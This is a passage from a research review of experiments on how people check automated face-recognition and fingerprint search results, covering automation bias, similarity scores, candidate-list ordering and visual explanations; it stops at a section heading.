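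The likely reason is a change in response bias, meaning how readily a checker says "match". Sensitivity, or how well the checker tells matches from mismatches, can stay the same. Suppose a checker's impression of likeness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for pairs of photos showing different people and 1.5 for pairs showing the same person. If half of the pairs are mismatches, the checker is right most often by saying "match" whenever the impression is above 0.75. The checker then wrongly accepts 23 percent of mismatches.

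If only 10 percent of pairs are mismatches, most doubtful pairs are genuine, and a person will be right most often by lowering the bar to −0.71. Overall accuracy then rises from 77 to 91 percent, but the person misses 76 percent of the mismatches. Being right most often is therefore the wrong goal at a checkpoint, which exists to catch impostors. Papesh and Goldinger's participants lowered the bar only part of the way.

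This effect did not appear in one set of experiments, where people caught mismatches about equally often whether mismatches made up 2 percent or half of the pairs. But according to the 2024 paper, professionals show the effect too. *You shall not pass* compares it to misses in baggage screening and radiology, where targets are also rare.

### Choosing from a candidate list

An operator checking a candidate list has a harder job, because the software has picked every stranger on it for their resemblance to the person being searched for. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how much harder in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs for each applicant, and showed students the eight highest-scoring faces. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring stranger with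 an older photograph of the applicant. The students had to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched.

The students got 45 percent of the lists right when the applicant was an adult and 39 percent when it was a child. Someone who always answered that the applicant wasn't on the list would have scored 50 percent without catching any fraud. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports that the students correctly rejected only 45 percent of the lists without the applicant. In the other 55 percent, they picked a stranger, who could become a suspect in a police search.

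White and colleagues then tested passport staff, allowing 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff checked about 60 such lists a day at work. Scores among the passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 percent and were not linked to years in the job. The reviewers in the 2018 study did beat students, so job title isn't a reliable guide to how good someone is. White and colleagues suggest choosing staff by testing them on this task. *Selecting police super-recognisers* used the same kind of list to test police super-recognizers and confirmed that they were unusually good.

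The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, the examiners were as likely as anyone else to say that nobody matched.

In an older experiment with ten-face line-ups assembled by people, the error rate was about 30 percent. White and colleagues think their lists were harder because the adults' photographs were taken almost ten years apart and because a search of a million faces finds very good lookalikes. In a US government test, the software put the right person in the top eight about 90 percent of the time, but that is of limited use if the operator then gets half the lists wrong.

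### When the screen already shows an answer

At a passport gate, the operator sees the system's answer along with the faces. Fysh and Bindemann simulated this in three experiments with 30 students each (*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, 2018). The students judged 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which were mismatches. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60 percent of the pairs, wrong for 20 percent and "unresolved" for the rest.

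In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels. In the second, they told the students that some labels were wrong and asked them to check each pair carefully.

| Instruction | Pair | Accuracy with a correct label | Accuracy with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 61% |
| Check carefully | Same person | 85% | 66% |
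| Check carefully | Different people | 70% | 48% |

The students couldn't fully ignore the labels, and checking them widened the gap. They caught fewer than half of the mismatches when the label wrongly said "same", compared with 69 percent when it said "unresolved".

In the third experiment, the researchers first built up trust by removing all wrong labels from the first two-thirds of the test and telling students after each early answer whether it was right. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy on mismatches was 39 points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. That number should be treated with caution, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in that part of the test, so the figure for wrong labels rests on 30 judgements.

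Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) studied what the labels change in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult face pairs on paper and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw no labels, while the others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair. The labels were right half the time. The volunteers rated how certain they were on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted any rating on the "same" side as a match.

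| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

To calculate sensitivity, the researchers convert the first two percentages into positions on a bell curve and subtract the second from the first. For the "same person" label, 72 percent lies 0.58 standard deviations above the middle and 25 percent lies 0.67 below it. The difference is 1.25, or 1.24 with unrounded figures. Response bias is half the sum of the two positions with the sign reversed, so a higher number means people are more reluctant to say "same".

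Fysh and Bindemann's labels clearly shifted response bias, but the differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error. People probably studied the faces as carefully as before but accepted a weaker likeness when the label read "same". If the labels had drawn attention away from the faces, sensitivity should have fallen.

Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. More volunteers distrusted people (18 percent) than computers (8 percent), but both kinds of label had the same effect. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion. A follow-up, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), found that the system's answer influenced people more when the faces were masked, which makes them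 harder to compare.

### Advice from an accurate system

Those labels were wrong far more often than a good system would be. Carragher and Hancock tested more realistic advice in five experiments with 608 people recruited online. Everyone judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84, for which some people saw a system's answer and control groups saw only that the system was offline. The control groups didn't improve. The table shows the results for everyone else.

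| What was different about the advice | System alone | People alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate system | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Same, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accurate system, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accurate system, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor system, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor system, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
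| System wrong on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| System wrong on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Good advice made people more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. The similarity score made no significant difference. In the first experiment, the system made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while people who could see its answers made nearly 14. At most two of theirs could have come from accepting the system's mistakes, so they must have wrongly overruled it at least about 12 times, even though the researchers had told them it was right 97.6 percent of the time.

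The same people also accepted some of the system's errors. When it wrongly labelled a mismatched pair "same", accuracy on that pair fell by about 15 percentage points compared with unaided judgement. So the experiment showed both automation bias and its opposite, disuse.

More encouragingly, the poor system's advice did no harm, even when people didn't know it was barely better than chance. People seem able to sense roughly how reliable a system is overall, but not whether it is right about a particular pair.

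The last experiment tested the best argument for human checking, that people will catch mistakes that are obvious to them. Fysh and Bindemann mention reports of such mistakes, in which passport gates accepted men as women. Carragher and Hancock made one system err only on pairs that at least 89 percent of people had judged correctly without help. They expected people using this system to be more accurate than the system alone, but people were not, and their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the system's answer was wrong.

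### Trust and time pressure

If people overrule a good system too often, trusting it more should help. Carragher and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 160 people and a system that was right on 38 of 40 face pairs. People's accuracy rose from 82.2 percent without the system's advice to 91.3 percent with it, below the system's own 95 percent. The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system typically gained 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the other 30.

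But trust also made people less likely to catch errors. People who trusted the system corrected an average of 1.06 of its two mistakes, compared with 1.33 for people who didn't. Across the whole group, people corrected an average of about 1.1 of the system's mistakes and added about 2.6 new ones by overruling it when it was right.

Thirty-seven of the 160 participants beat the system by making fewer than two mistakes, and 15 of those made none. With only 40 pairs, luck probably helped some of them, but people who did at least as well as the system had also been more accurate than the rest without advice (85.7 percent against 79.2). The participants seem to have known that they would do worse than the system alone. Before the second half, only 12 of them predicted that they would beat its 95 percent.

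Border officers also have to work fast. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. People first gave their own answer, then saw the system's answer and gave a final one. The system was right on 92.3 percent of the pairs. Its advice raised average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent and helped most when people had only two seconds.

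People switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. They were most easily swayed when unsure. On pairs that the system got wrong, they gave up a correct answer 33 percent of the time if they had been guessing and 7 percent if they had felt definite. Still, they made more mistakes by deferring too little than by deferring too much. Of about 2,120 mistakes in their final answers, at least 1,340 were on pairs that the system had got right.

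Hua and colleagues expected people in a hurry to accept more of the system's errors, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### Letting a formula combine the answers

Combining a person's rating with a system's can be more accurate than using either alone, if the two ratings are made independently. In a 2018 study, Phillips, Yates and colleagues averaged independent ratings and found that one forensic examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined.

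An example with invented ratings shows why this can work. Suppose the operator and the system each rate a pair of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same person), and the pair counts as a match if the average is above 0. If the system gives a pair 3 and the operator, slightly doubtful, gives it −1, the average is 1 and the match stands. An operator with the final say might have overruled it. If the system gives another pair 1, but the operator is sure the faces differ and gives it −3, the average is −1 and the false match is rejected.

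Asking for the operator's opinion first isn't enough. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people gave their own answer first and decided how much weight to give the system's, but they still did worse than the system. They couldn't look at the faces again, which may have made the weighing harder. The 2018 study instead used a formula to weigh the answers.

Averaging people's judgments with a system's helps less when both make the same mistakes. Carragher and Hancock compared people's accuracy on each pair with a real network's scores. Pairs that people found hard tended to be hard for the network too, though the correlation was much weaker for mismatches (0.27) than for matches (0.56). Carragher and Hancock suggest keeping a way for the operator to report glaring errors, since an average could hide them.

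### How realistic is the advice in these experiments?

Fysh and Bindemann, and Howard and colleagues, made up their labels without using a real system's results, so the wrong labels fell on arbitrary pairs of faces. A real system makes its false matches on the different people whose faces it scores as most similar. The experiments show that a label can sway people, but the size of the effect may differ in practice.

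Carragher, Hancock and their colleagues based their advice on a real network. It made no mistakes on the pairs in the 2022 and 2025 experiments, so the researchers added some, mostly on pairs whose scores were closest to the threshold. In the 2024 study, the network itself made two of the four errors. White and colleagues used real software to choose the strangers on their lists, but they included the right person far more often than would happen at real rates of fraud. They cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

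The tests of advice also used students or members of the public. Trained examiners might use a system's answers better, and participants' mistakes in these experiments could not lead to a wrongful arrest. On the other hand, in most of the experiments, half of the pairs were mismatches. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* tested rare mismatches and found that a system's advice helped people catch them but could also bias people's decisions.

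### Does a human check make a system safe?

A human check reduces the total number of mistakes only if people correct more errors than they add. Let e be the share of pairs that the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that people correct, and o the share of its right answers that people overrule. The check helps if:

e × c > (1 − e) × o

In the 2024 study, people corrected about 55 percent of the system's errors and overruled about 7 percent of its right answers. At those rates, checking improves accuracy only if the system is wrong more than about 11 percent of the time. That system was wrong 5 percent of the time, so people made the results worse.

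A more accurate system makes this harder. If a gate were wrong about one traveller in 1,000 and officers behaved like the people in that study, for every 2,000 travellers they would correct about one error and add roughly 136 new ones. Real officers would surely overrule the gate less often, because most travellers are easier to match than the pairs in a test. But they might also miss more of the gate's errors, because they would see them so rarely.

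The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a police force shouldn't. Dropping a good lead is usually less serious than arresting the wrong person, so a force might reasonably accept many needless rejections to prevent one false arrest. Such a force most needs to know how many of the system's false matches its own staff catch. White and colleagues suggest measuring staff performance at work by slipping cases with known answers into the candidate lists.

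## Does showing operators the score help them?

A system that reports only "match" or "mismatch" gives a pair that barely reaches the threshold the same label as a pair far above it. If operators could see the score, they might trust the system on clear cases and look harder at close ones. Carragher and Hancock found no added benefit from showing a score, but their participants could answer only "same" or "different", so the experiment couldn't detect a change in how sure people were.

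### Scores beside single pairs

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller and colleagues had people rate pairs of faces from 1 (definitely different) to 6 (definitely the same), then rate each pair again after seeing a face-recognition system's result. For 54 people the result was a score, and for 56 it was only the word "match" or "mismatch". The 160 pairs showed male faces, with an ethnic mix based on London's census, and only 16 were mismatches. The system was a real one and made no errors on these pairs. Participants knew that about 10 percent of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests.

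The advice improved both groups' sensitivity by about the same amount. But the group that saw only words became more willing to say "match", which led to more errors on mismatches. This shift appeared within the first quarter of the test, even in the ratings people gave before they saw the system's result for a pair. Most of the results they had seen by then were "match", so they probably expected another. The score group shifted the same way, but more slowly.

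Another 111 people judged the same pairs without any system. They leaned toward "match" about as much as the word-only group, and more than the score group. The words may therefore not have caused the bias. People tend to lean toward "match" anyway when mismatches are rare, and the scores may have reduced that tendency.

The clearest difference was in confidence. The researchers measured how far each person's rating moved after they saw the advice, as a share of how far it could have moved, so going from 4 to 5 on the six-point scale counted as half. In the score group, ratings moved most for the pairs furthest from the threshold. Across matching pairs, the correlation between the score and the change in rating was 0.68. In the word-only group it was −0.11, so those people gained about as much confidence on a borderline match as on an obvious one.

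Nobody in either group reached 100 percent, although everyone could have by copying the system's answers. One reason may be that the system's scores often differ from people's own sense of which faces look alike. When the third group rated similarity from 0 to 100, its ratings correlated only moderately with the system's scores (0.54 for matches and 0.43 for mismatches).

Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the score. Their results support this for single pairs, but they ran the score and word-only conditions as separate experiments, one after the other, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. More importantly, the system was never wrong, so the experiments can't show whether a score helps an operator catch a false match.

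### What the number looks like

The participants didn't see the system's own scores. Those ran from −0.1 to 1, and anything above 0.3 was a match. The researchers thought a threshold of 0.5 would be easier to understand, so they stretched the two halves of the scale separately:

- from 0.3 upward: shown score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (raw score − 0.3) ÷ 0.7
- below 0.3: shown score = 0.5 × (raw score + 0.1) ÷ 0.4

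A raw score of 0.35 is a match, but someone used to percentages might take it for a poor one. On the new scale it becomes 0.54, just above the threshold of 0.5. That is easier to read, but rescaling also changes how large the gaps look. Raw scores of 0.5 and 0.1 are equally far from the raw threshold, but they become 0.64 and 0.25, so the mismatch looks much more clear-cut than the match. A threshold of 0.5 also makes the score easier to mistake for a probability. The researchers say their choice of scale needs testing.

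Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a system that measured the distance between two faces and reported a match at 0.40 or less. They subtracted the distance from 1 and showed the result as a similarity percentage, which put the threshold at 60 percent. A pair could therefore be labelled "mismatch" while showing a similarity of 55 percent.

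### When the system makes mistakes

Kokje and colleagues used a system that did make errors. In their third experiment, 75 people judged 160 pairs, and the system's advice was wrong for 12 of those pairs. People always saw the verdict, and for half of the pairs they also saw the similarity percentage.

Seeing the percentage raised people's accuracy by 1.13 points, and all of the benefit came from pairs the system had got right. When the system was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage than without it, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. They were also more likely to call their answer "definite" when they could see the percentage.

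The experiment weakens the case for always showing the score. Seeing the percentage seems to have made people follow the system more, which helps when the system is right. Operators can use the score to spot an error only if the error scores near the threshold. Some errors do, but a lookalike or an identical twin can score well above it, and the high score then makes the operator more likely to accept the wrong person. The experiment included only 12 errors, so it could easily have missed a small benefit on some kinds of error.

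### Random scores on a candidate list

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a surveillance image of a robber and three candidates that a face search had supposedly returned. All three were presumably innocent, since the researchers had found them by looking online for people who resembled the robber. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the robber, then chose a culprit or said it was none of them.

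In a second task, with a different robber and different candidates, biographical details replaced the scores and were again assigned at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery took place, and one had served in the military. The last column of the table covers only the people who chose a candidate, 110 in the first task and 84 in the second.

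| Information beside the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of culprit choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

People rated a face as more similar to the robber when it came with a higher score, but they weren't more likely to choose it. The biographical details did affect choices, with half going to the man with the criminal record, but their overall effect on the ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

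The paper concludes that both kinds of information made it harder to identify the culprit, but the evidence doesn't establish this for the scores. About three-quarters of the participants picked an innocent man in the first task, but nobody did the task without scores, so the scores may not have contributed to the errors. All three scores also look high without a threshold to compare them with. A participant could have taken 84 as a good match and then decided by looking at the faces.

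Another weakness of the experiment is that most participants did poorly on a six-item attention check. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one error, but that would have left only 21 of the 149 people, so they kept everyone. Inattention could explain why 22 people accused a man who had been in prison at the time, since perhaps they noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

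The faces in the first task were all white and those in the second were all Black, while most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to tell apart, and they are more easily swayed when a judgment is hard. Race may therefore partly explain why the biographies had a stronger effect. Stewart and Kukucka's peer reviewers raised this problem. One of them also pointed out that participants saw each kind of information only once, so they had no chance to learn how far to trust it, as a daily user of a system might.

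The case for hiding a candidate's criminal record is much stronger than for hiding the score because a record, unlike a genuine score, provides no evidence about whether two photographs show the same person.

### Hiding the score and shuffling the list

Some of the best evidence on candidate lists comes from fingerprints. Police software compares a mark from a crime scene with millions of stored prints and returns a ranked list, much as a face search does. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, inserted altered lists into the routine work of 23 fingerprint examiners, who didn't know they were taking part in a study. In the first experiment, each examiner checked 160 marks against lists of 10 or 20 prints. Some lists contained the matching print at or near the top or bottom, but most didn't contain it.

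The examiners missed the matching print between 26 and 31 percent of the time, wherever it was on the list. But they spent longer on a print at the top, and when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down. False identifications were rare, at 49 in 55,200 comparisons, and 37 of those may have been clerical errors. The false identifications clustered in the first two places on the list.

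Examiners may have made more false identifications near the top of the list because the prints there were better lookalikes. Dror and Wertheim reject that explanation because some of the false identifications came from lists that also contained the true match further down. Their evidence doesn't fully rule it out, since an examiner could mistake a good lookalike for the match and then miss the true one.

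A second experiment changed the scores and reordered some of the lists. Widening the gaps between scores had no clear effect on how many matches the examiners missed. Reordering the lists raised the odds of missing a match by about 47 percent, but a third experiment found no such increase. The prints in the reordered lists carried scores that didn't belong to them, so neither experiment shows what happens when an examiner gets a shuffled list with no scores.

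Dror and Wertheim call it "far from clear" that random order is warranted, because the ranking may help examiners more than it biases them. Stewart and Kukucka later made the idea sound more settled, reporting that some fingerprint examiners have advocated removing the score and shuffling the list. They cite Gibb and Riemen's *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023), which describes the Dutch police's fingerprint system. Gibb and Riemen write only that the Dutch police are considering the idea and that it needs more research.

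Telling people to ignore the scores seems to be a poor substitute for hiding them. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) copied the Italian police's face-search system, which returns 50 candidates with a similarity percentage for each. They had 180 untrained people study a face for five seconds and then look for it in such lists. Some saw the percentages, some saw them but were told to ignore them, and some saw none.

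The percentages made no significant difference to accuracy. With only 20 people in each version of the test, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. When the faces appeared one at a time, people told to ignore the percentages opened the side-by-side comparison with the target about 47 times on average, against 27 for people who saw no percentages. The extra checking didn't make them more accurate.

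Stewart and Kukucka suggest showing candidates one at a time, as in some eyewitness line-ups, so that people don't just pick the most similar face. Naser and colleagues' experiment also casts doubt on this proposal. When the target was missing, participants picked a wrong face from 40 percent of the lists that showed faces one at a time, compared with 28 percent of those that showed them in a grid. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants also relied partly on memory, which an operator with the probe image on the screen doesn't have to do.

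### Can both recommendations be right?

The recommendations to always show the score and to hide it come from nearly opposite situations. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, the system was never wrong, so following it always helped. Stewart and Kukucka used random scores and never included the culprit on the list, so following the scores could only do harm. Real searches fall somewhere in between.

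The score's use also depends on the setting. For a single pair, such as a traveller and a passport, it shows how far the pair is from the threshold. On a candidate list, where every face scored higher than the rest of the gallery, the order of the faces is the useful part.

Suppose a search returns ten faces and the wanted person is among them half the time. When he is, he comes first in 80 percent of those searches. The top face is then the right one in 40 percent of all searches, and each of the other nine is right in only about 1 percent. The ranking therefore helps operators decide where to look first, and shuffling the faces would lose that information. But the top face is still more likely to be wrong than right, so its rank is a poor reason to accept it as a match.

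The two recommendations can therefore be combined. A border officer checking one pair could see the score with its threshold marked, while someone reviewing a candidate list could compare the faces before seeing any scores. None of these experiments tested that combination, and Kokje and colleagues' results suggest that even the border officer would gain little when the system is wrong.

### Judging first and seeing the score afterwards

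Operators could see the score only after they have compared the faces and recorded an answer. They could still change the answer, but both versions would stay on file. Forensic scientists call this approach linear sequential unmasking. The Dutch fingerprint system applies it to the prints themselves. According to Gibb and Riemen, examiners must finish analysing the crime-scene mark before they see the candidate's print, so that details in the clear print don't lead them to "find" the same details in a blurred mark.

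Seeing someone else's opinion before deciding can sway a person's judgment of a face match. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short security-camera-style clips, each followed by a photograph. Before some of the photographs, participants read that a super-recognizer had judged the face a match or a non-match. When the photograph showed a different person, participants were right about 5.0 times out of 6 after reading "non-match" and 4.5 times after reading "match". When it showed the same person, they were right more often after reading "match". However, the opinion was attributed to a human expert rather than a system, and nobody received it after deciding, so the experiment did not test whether delaying the opinion would reduce the bias.

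Judging each pair before seeing the system's result may protect people from its influence less than it seems to. Everyone in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues did this, but their first ratings still drifted toward "match" because of the system's verdicts on earlier pairs. Finishing a whole batch before seeing any results would prevent that, but border officers can't keep a queue of travellers waiting. Hua and colleagues also had participants answer first, but neither team compared this order with showing the result from the start, so it isn't known whether the delay improves the final decision.

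The better argument for the delay is that it leaves a record of the operator's first rating. If an operator rates a pair 2, sees a high score and changes the rating to 6, a supervisor can tell that the score changed the operator's mind. Without that record, the system's match and the operator's agreement look like two independent pieces of evidence, and a detective or a court may count the same score twice.

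## Do explanations help people catch errors?

A score often can't reveal a lookalike, so developers hope an explanation will give the operator a reason to doubt a particular match. *Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023) reported that nobody had yet tested explanations from interpretable face-identification systems on users. Such tests are still rare, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as spotting synthetic faces and matching hotel rooms.

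### Experiments with face matching

In an experiment in the 2023 paper, 21 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The paper's system cuts each face into 64 patches and compares the patches of one face with those of the other. Its explanation is a picture showing how strongly it linked the patches. An older system, DeepFace-EMD, also compares patches. People who used explanations from these two systems got about 74 and 75 percent of the pairs right, substantially more than people who used a conventional network that compares whole faces.

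This is direct but limited evidence that explanations help. The sample was small, at 21 people, and the comparison was between users of different systems, so some of the gain may have come from the systems themselves. Unaided people also scored about 75 percent in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, although the photographs were different.

Zee, Gali and Nwogu (2019), in *Enhancing Human Face Recognition with an Interpretable Neural Network*, tested whether interpreting a network could help people tell two similar-looking Indian actresses apart. People who didn't know the actresses initially did barely better than chance. The researchers concluded that interpreting the network improved people's understanding. But learning two particular faces differs from checking a stranger's passport, because a border officer can't study each traveller in advance.

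Other experiments tested a similarity percentage, which Kokje and colleagues treat as a basic explanation of a verdict. In the experiment described earlier, it helped only when the system was right. A second study, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), let people decide whether to see the percentage. People followed the system less often when they had to ask for the percentage than when it was always on the screen. They accepted fewer of the system's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

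The same study tested whether it helps to delay the system's answer. People first judged each pair of faces on their own, then saw the system's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They followed the delayed answer less often than one shown from the start, but were about as accurate overall.

Telling people how reliable the system is didn't make a clear difference either. In their first study, Kokje and colleagues showed 94 people advice from one system, which was correct about 93 percent of the time. In one part of the test, the researchers described the system as 95 percent accurate, in another they described it as 70 percent accurate, and in a third they gave no figure. People's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three parts.

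### Spotting synthetic faces

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2023) ran the largest experiment on explanations and faces, reported in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*. They asked 1,260 people whether photographs of faces were real or computer-generated, rather than whether two photographs showed the same person. Everyone judged 18 images without help and another 18 with the AI's verdict, its heat map or both.

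People were right about 56 percent of the time without help. The verdict alone raised this to 59 percent, or 61 percent when it came from a more accurate model. With the heat map, accuracy stayed at about 56 percent, whether or not people also saw the verdict. This was true even for models trained to concentrate on the regions that people consider important.

Adding the map to the verdict also made people agree with the AI more often. Boyd and colleagues suggest that seeing a reason made people more confident in a verdict that was often wrong. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They compared each group with its own unaided answers and found a significant gain only in the group shown the verdict alone, which doesn't show that the map cancelled the verdict's benefit.

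The AI was also inaccurate. Its two versions were right only about 50 and 60 percent of the time, so their maps can't have contained much useful evidence. The display may have made things worse by cycling through ten models' maps over ten seconds. A still map from an accurate face matcher might do better.

In a further test, Boyd and colleagues replaced the AI's verdicts with labels that were right 90 percent of the time. People who didn't know the labels' accuracy scored 63 percent, and people who did scored 65. With 50 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far less accurate than the labels.

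### Dog breeds and hotel rooms

In Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen's *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), 320 people had to accept or reject an image classifier's label. This is close to an operator's job, although the labels were for everyday things or dog breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw a heat map, and others also saw three similar photographs with the same label from its training data.

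| What people saw | Accuracy on everyday images | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and a Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and a heat map made by covering parts of the image | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and a map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Dog breeds are the closer parallel to faces, because most people can't easily tell similar breeds apart. With dogs, no explanation helped people more than the score alone, and the covering map and the similar examples made them perform significantly worse.

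But these figures come from an unusual mix of images. The classifier mislabeled two-thirds of them, and half of the mislabeled images were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them slightly to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for a realistic mix of unaltered photographs. For dogs in that mix, people who saw similar examples did best, at 82.9 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for a simple rule that accepted any label with a confidence score of at least 0.5. People who saw only the score, or the score and a heat map, did worse than the rule. Similar examples may therefore help people check ordinary photographs but mislead them when someone has tampered with the images.

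Heat maps helped on unaltered everyday images. People with a heat map beat the equivalent rule by about 6 to 8 percentage points, while people with only the score beat it by 4. However, one of the maps that helped was the map of the most prominent object. A separate program made that map without using the classifier, so it couldn't have revealed anything about the reasons for the classifier's output. It may have just encouraged people to look at the object again.

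For faces, the nearest equivalent of a similar example might be another photograph of the candidate. A second passport picture could show whether a likeness holds when the angle or hairstyle changes. Testing this would be useful, since many galleries already hold several photographs of a person.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts identify the hotel rooms in pictures linked to human trafficking. Like a search of a face gallery, it returns a ranked list of possible matches. Some of the 54 participants could open a heat map showing which parts of two rooms the system had rated most alike.

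Each person tried to identify two easy rooms and two hard ones, and could name several hotels in order of preference. An answer scored 1 if the right hotel came first, 0.5 if it came second, and 0 if it was missing. On the hard rooms, people averaged 0.69 with the heat map available and 0.63 without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time and confidence.

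The study's final comparison covered only 45 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The number was this low partly because the researchers dropped seven people who had access to the heat map but never opened it. Real operators may ignore explanations too, so a buyer would want to know how the whole group did, including those seven.

### How an explanation could help

Explanations can help operators catch errors by directing their attention. The Australian university UNSW (2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which 37 super-recognizers and 68 other people examined photographs of faces. The super-recognizers tended to look at the parts that best distinguish one person from another. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that untrained people match faces more accurately when told to focus on particular features.

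A heat map can leave out useful differences. Wazzan and colleagues show two rooms from different hotels. The map highlighted the decorative cloths across the beds, which had different stripes, but not the lamps, which also differed. A careful viewer could have used the map to notice that the stripes didn't match, but someone who took the highlighting as proof of a match would have missed both differences.

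An explanation can also reveal that a classifier has a bad reason for its answer, such as relying on snow to recognize wolves. This helps only if the viewer can tell that the reason is bad. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, trained one face-recognition model on a balanced set of artificial faces. They trained two others on sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people then compared heat maps from the first, fair model with maps from one of the two biased models.

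When the biased model had seen dark-skinned faces only from the front, people chose the fair model 52.8 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When it had seen light-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the biased model 58.1 percent of the time. A shortage of side views in the training data doesn't show up clearly on a heat map, as a model's reliance on a patch of snow does. Heat maps may therefore be better at showing that a system focuses on the wrong thing than at revealing gaps in what it has learned.

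### How it could do harm

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Boyd and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Estrada-Real and colleagues warn that an accurate description of two lookalikes could have the same effect.

Overall accuracy can rise despite this kind of harm. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, 50 of which are wrong. Without explanations, operators catch 25 of the 50 false matches and wrongly reject 66 of the 950 correct ones, making 91 mistakes. With explanations, they become more trusting. They wrongly reject only 38 correct matches but catch only 15 false ones, making 73 mistakes. Their accuracy rises from 90.9 to 92.7 percent, but they accept 35 false matches instead of 25.

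Explanations can also slow people down. In the hotel study, participants with access to the map took about 20 seconds longer on both easy and hard rooms. That difference may be due to chance, but even a few extra seconds per traveller would matter at a busy border.

### Do the maps that score best help people most?

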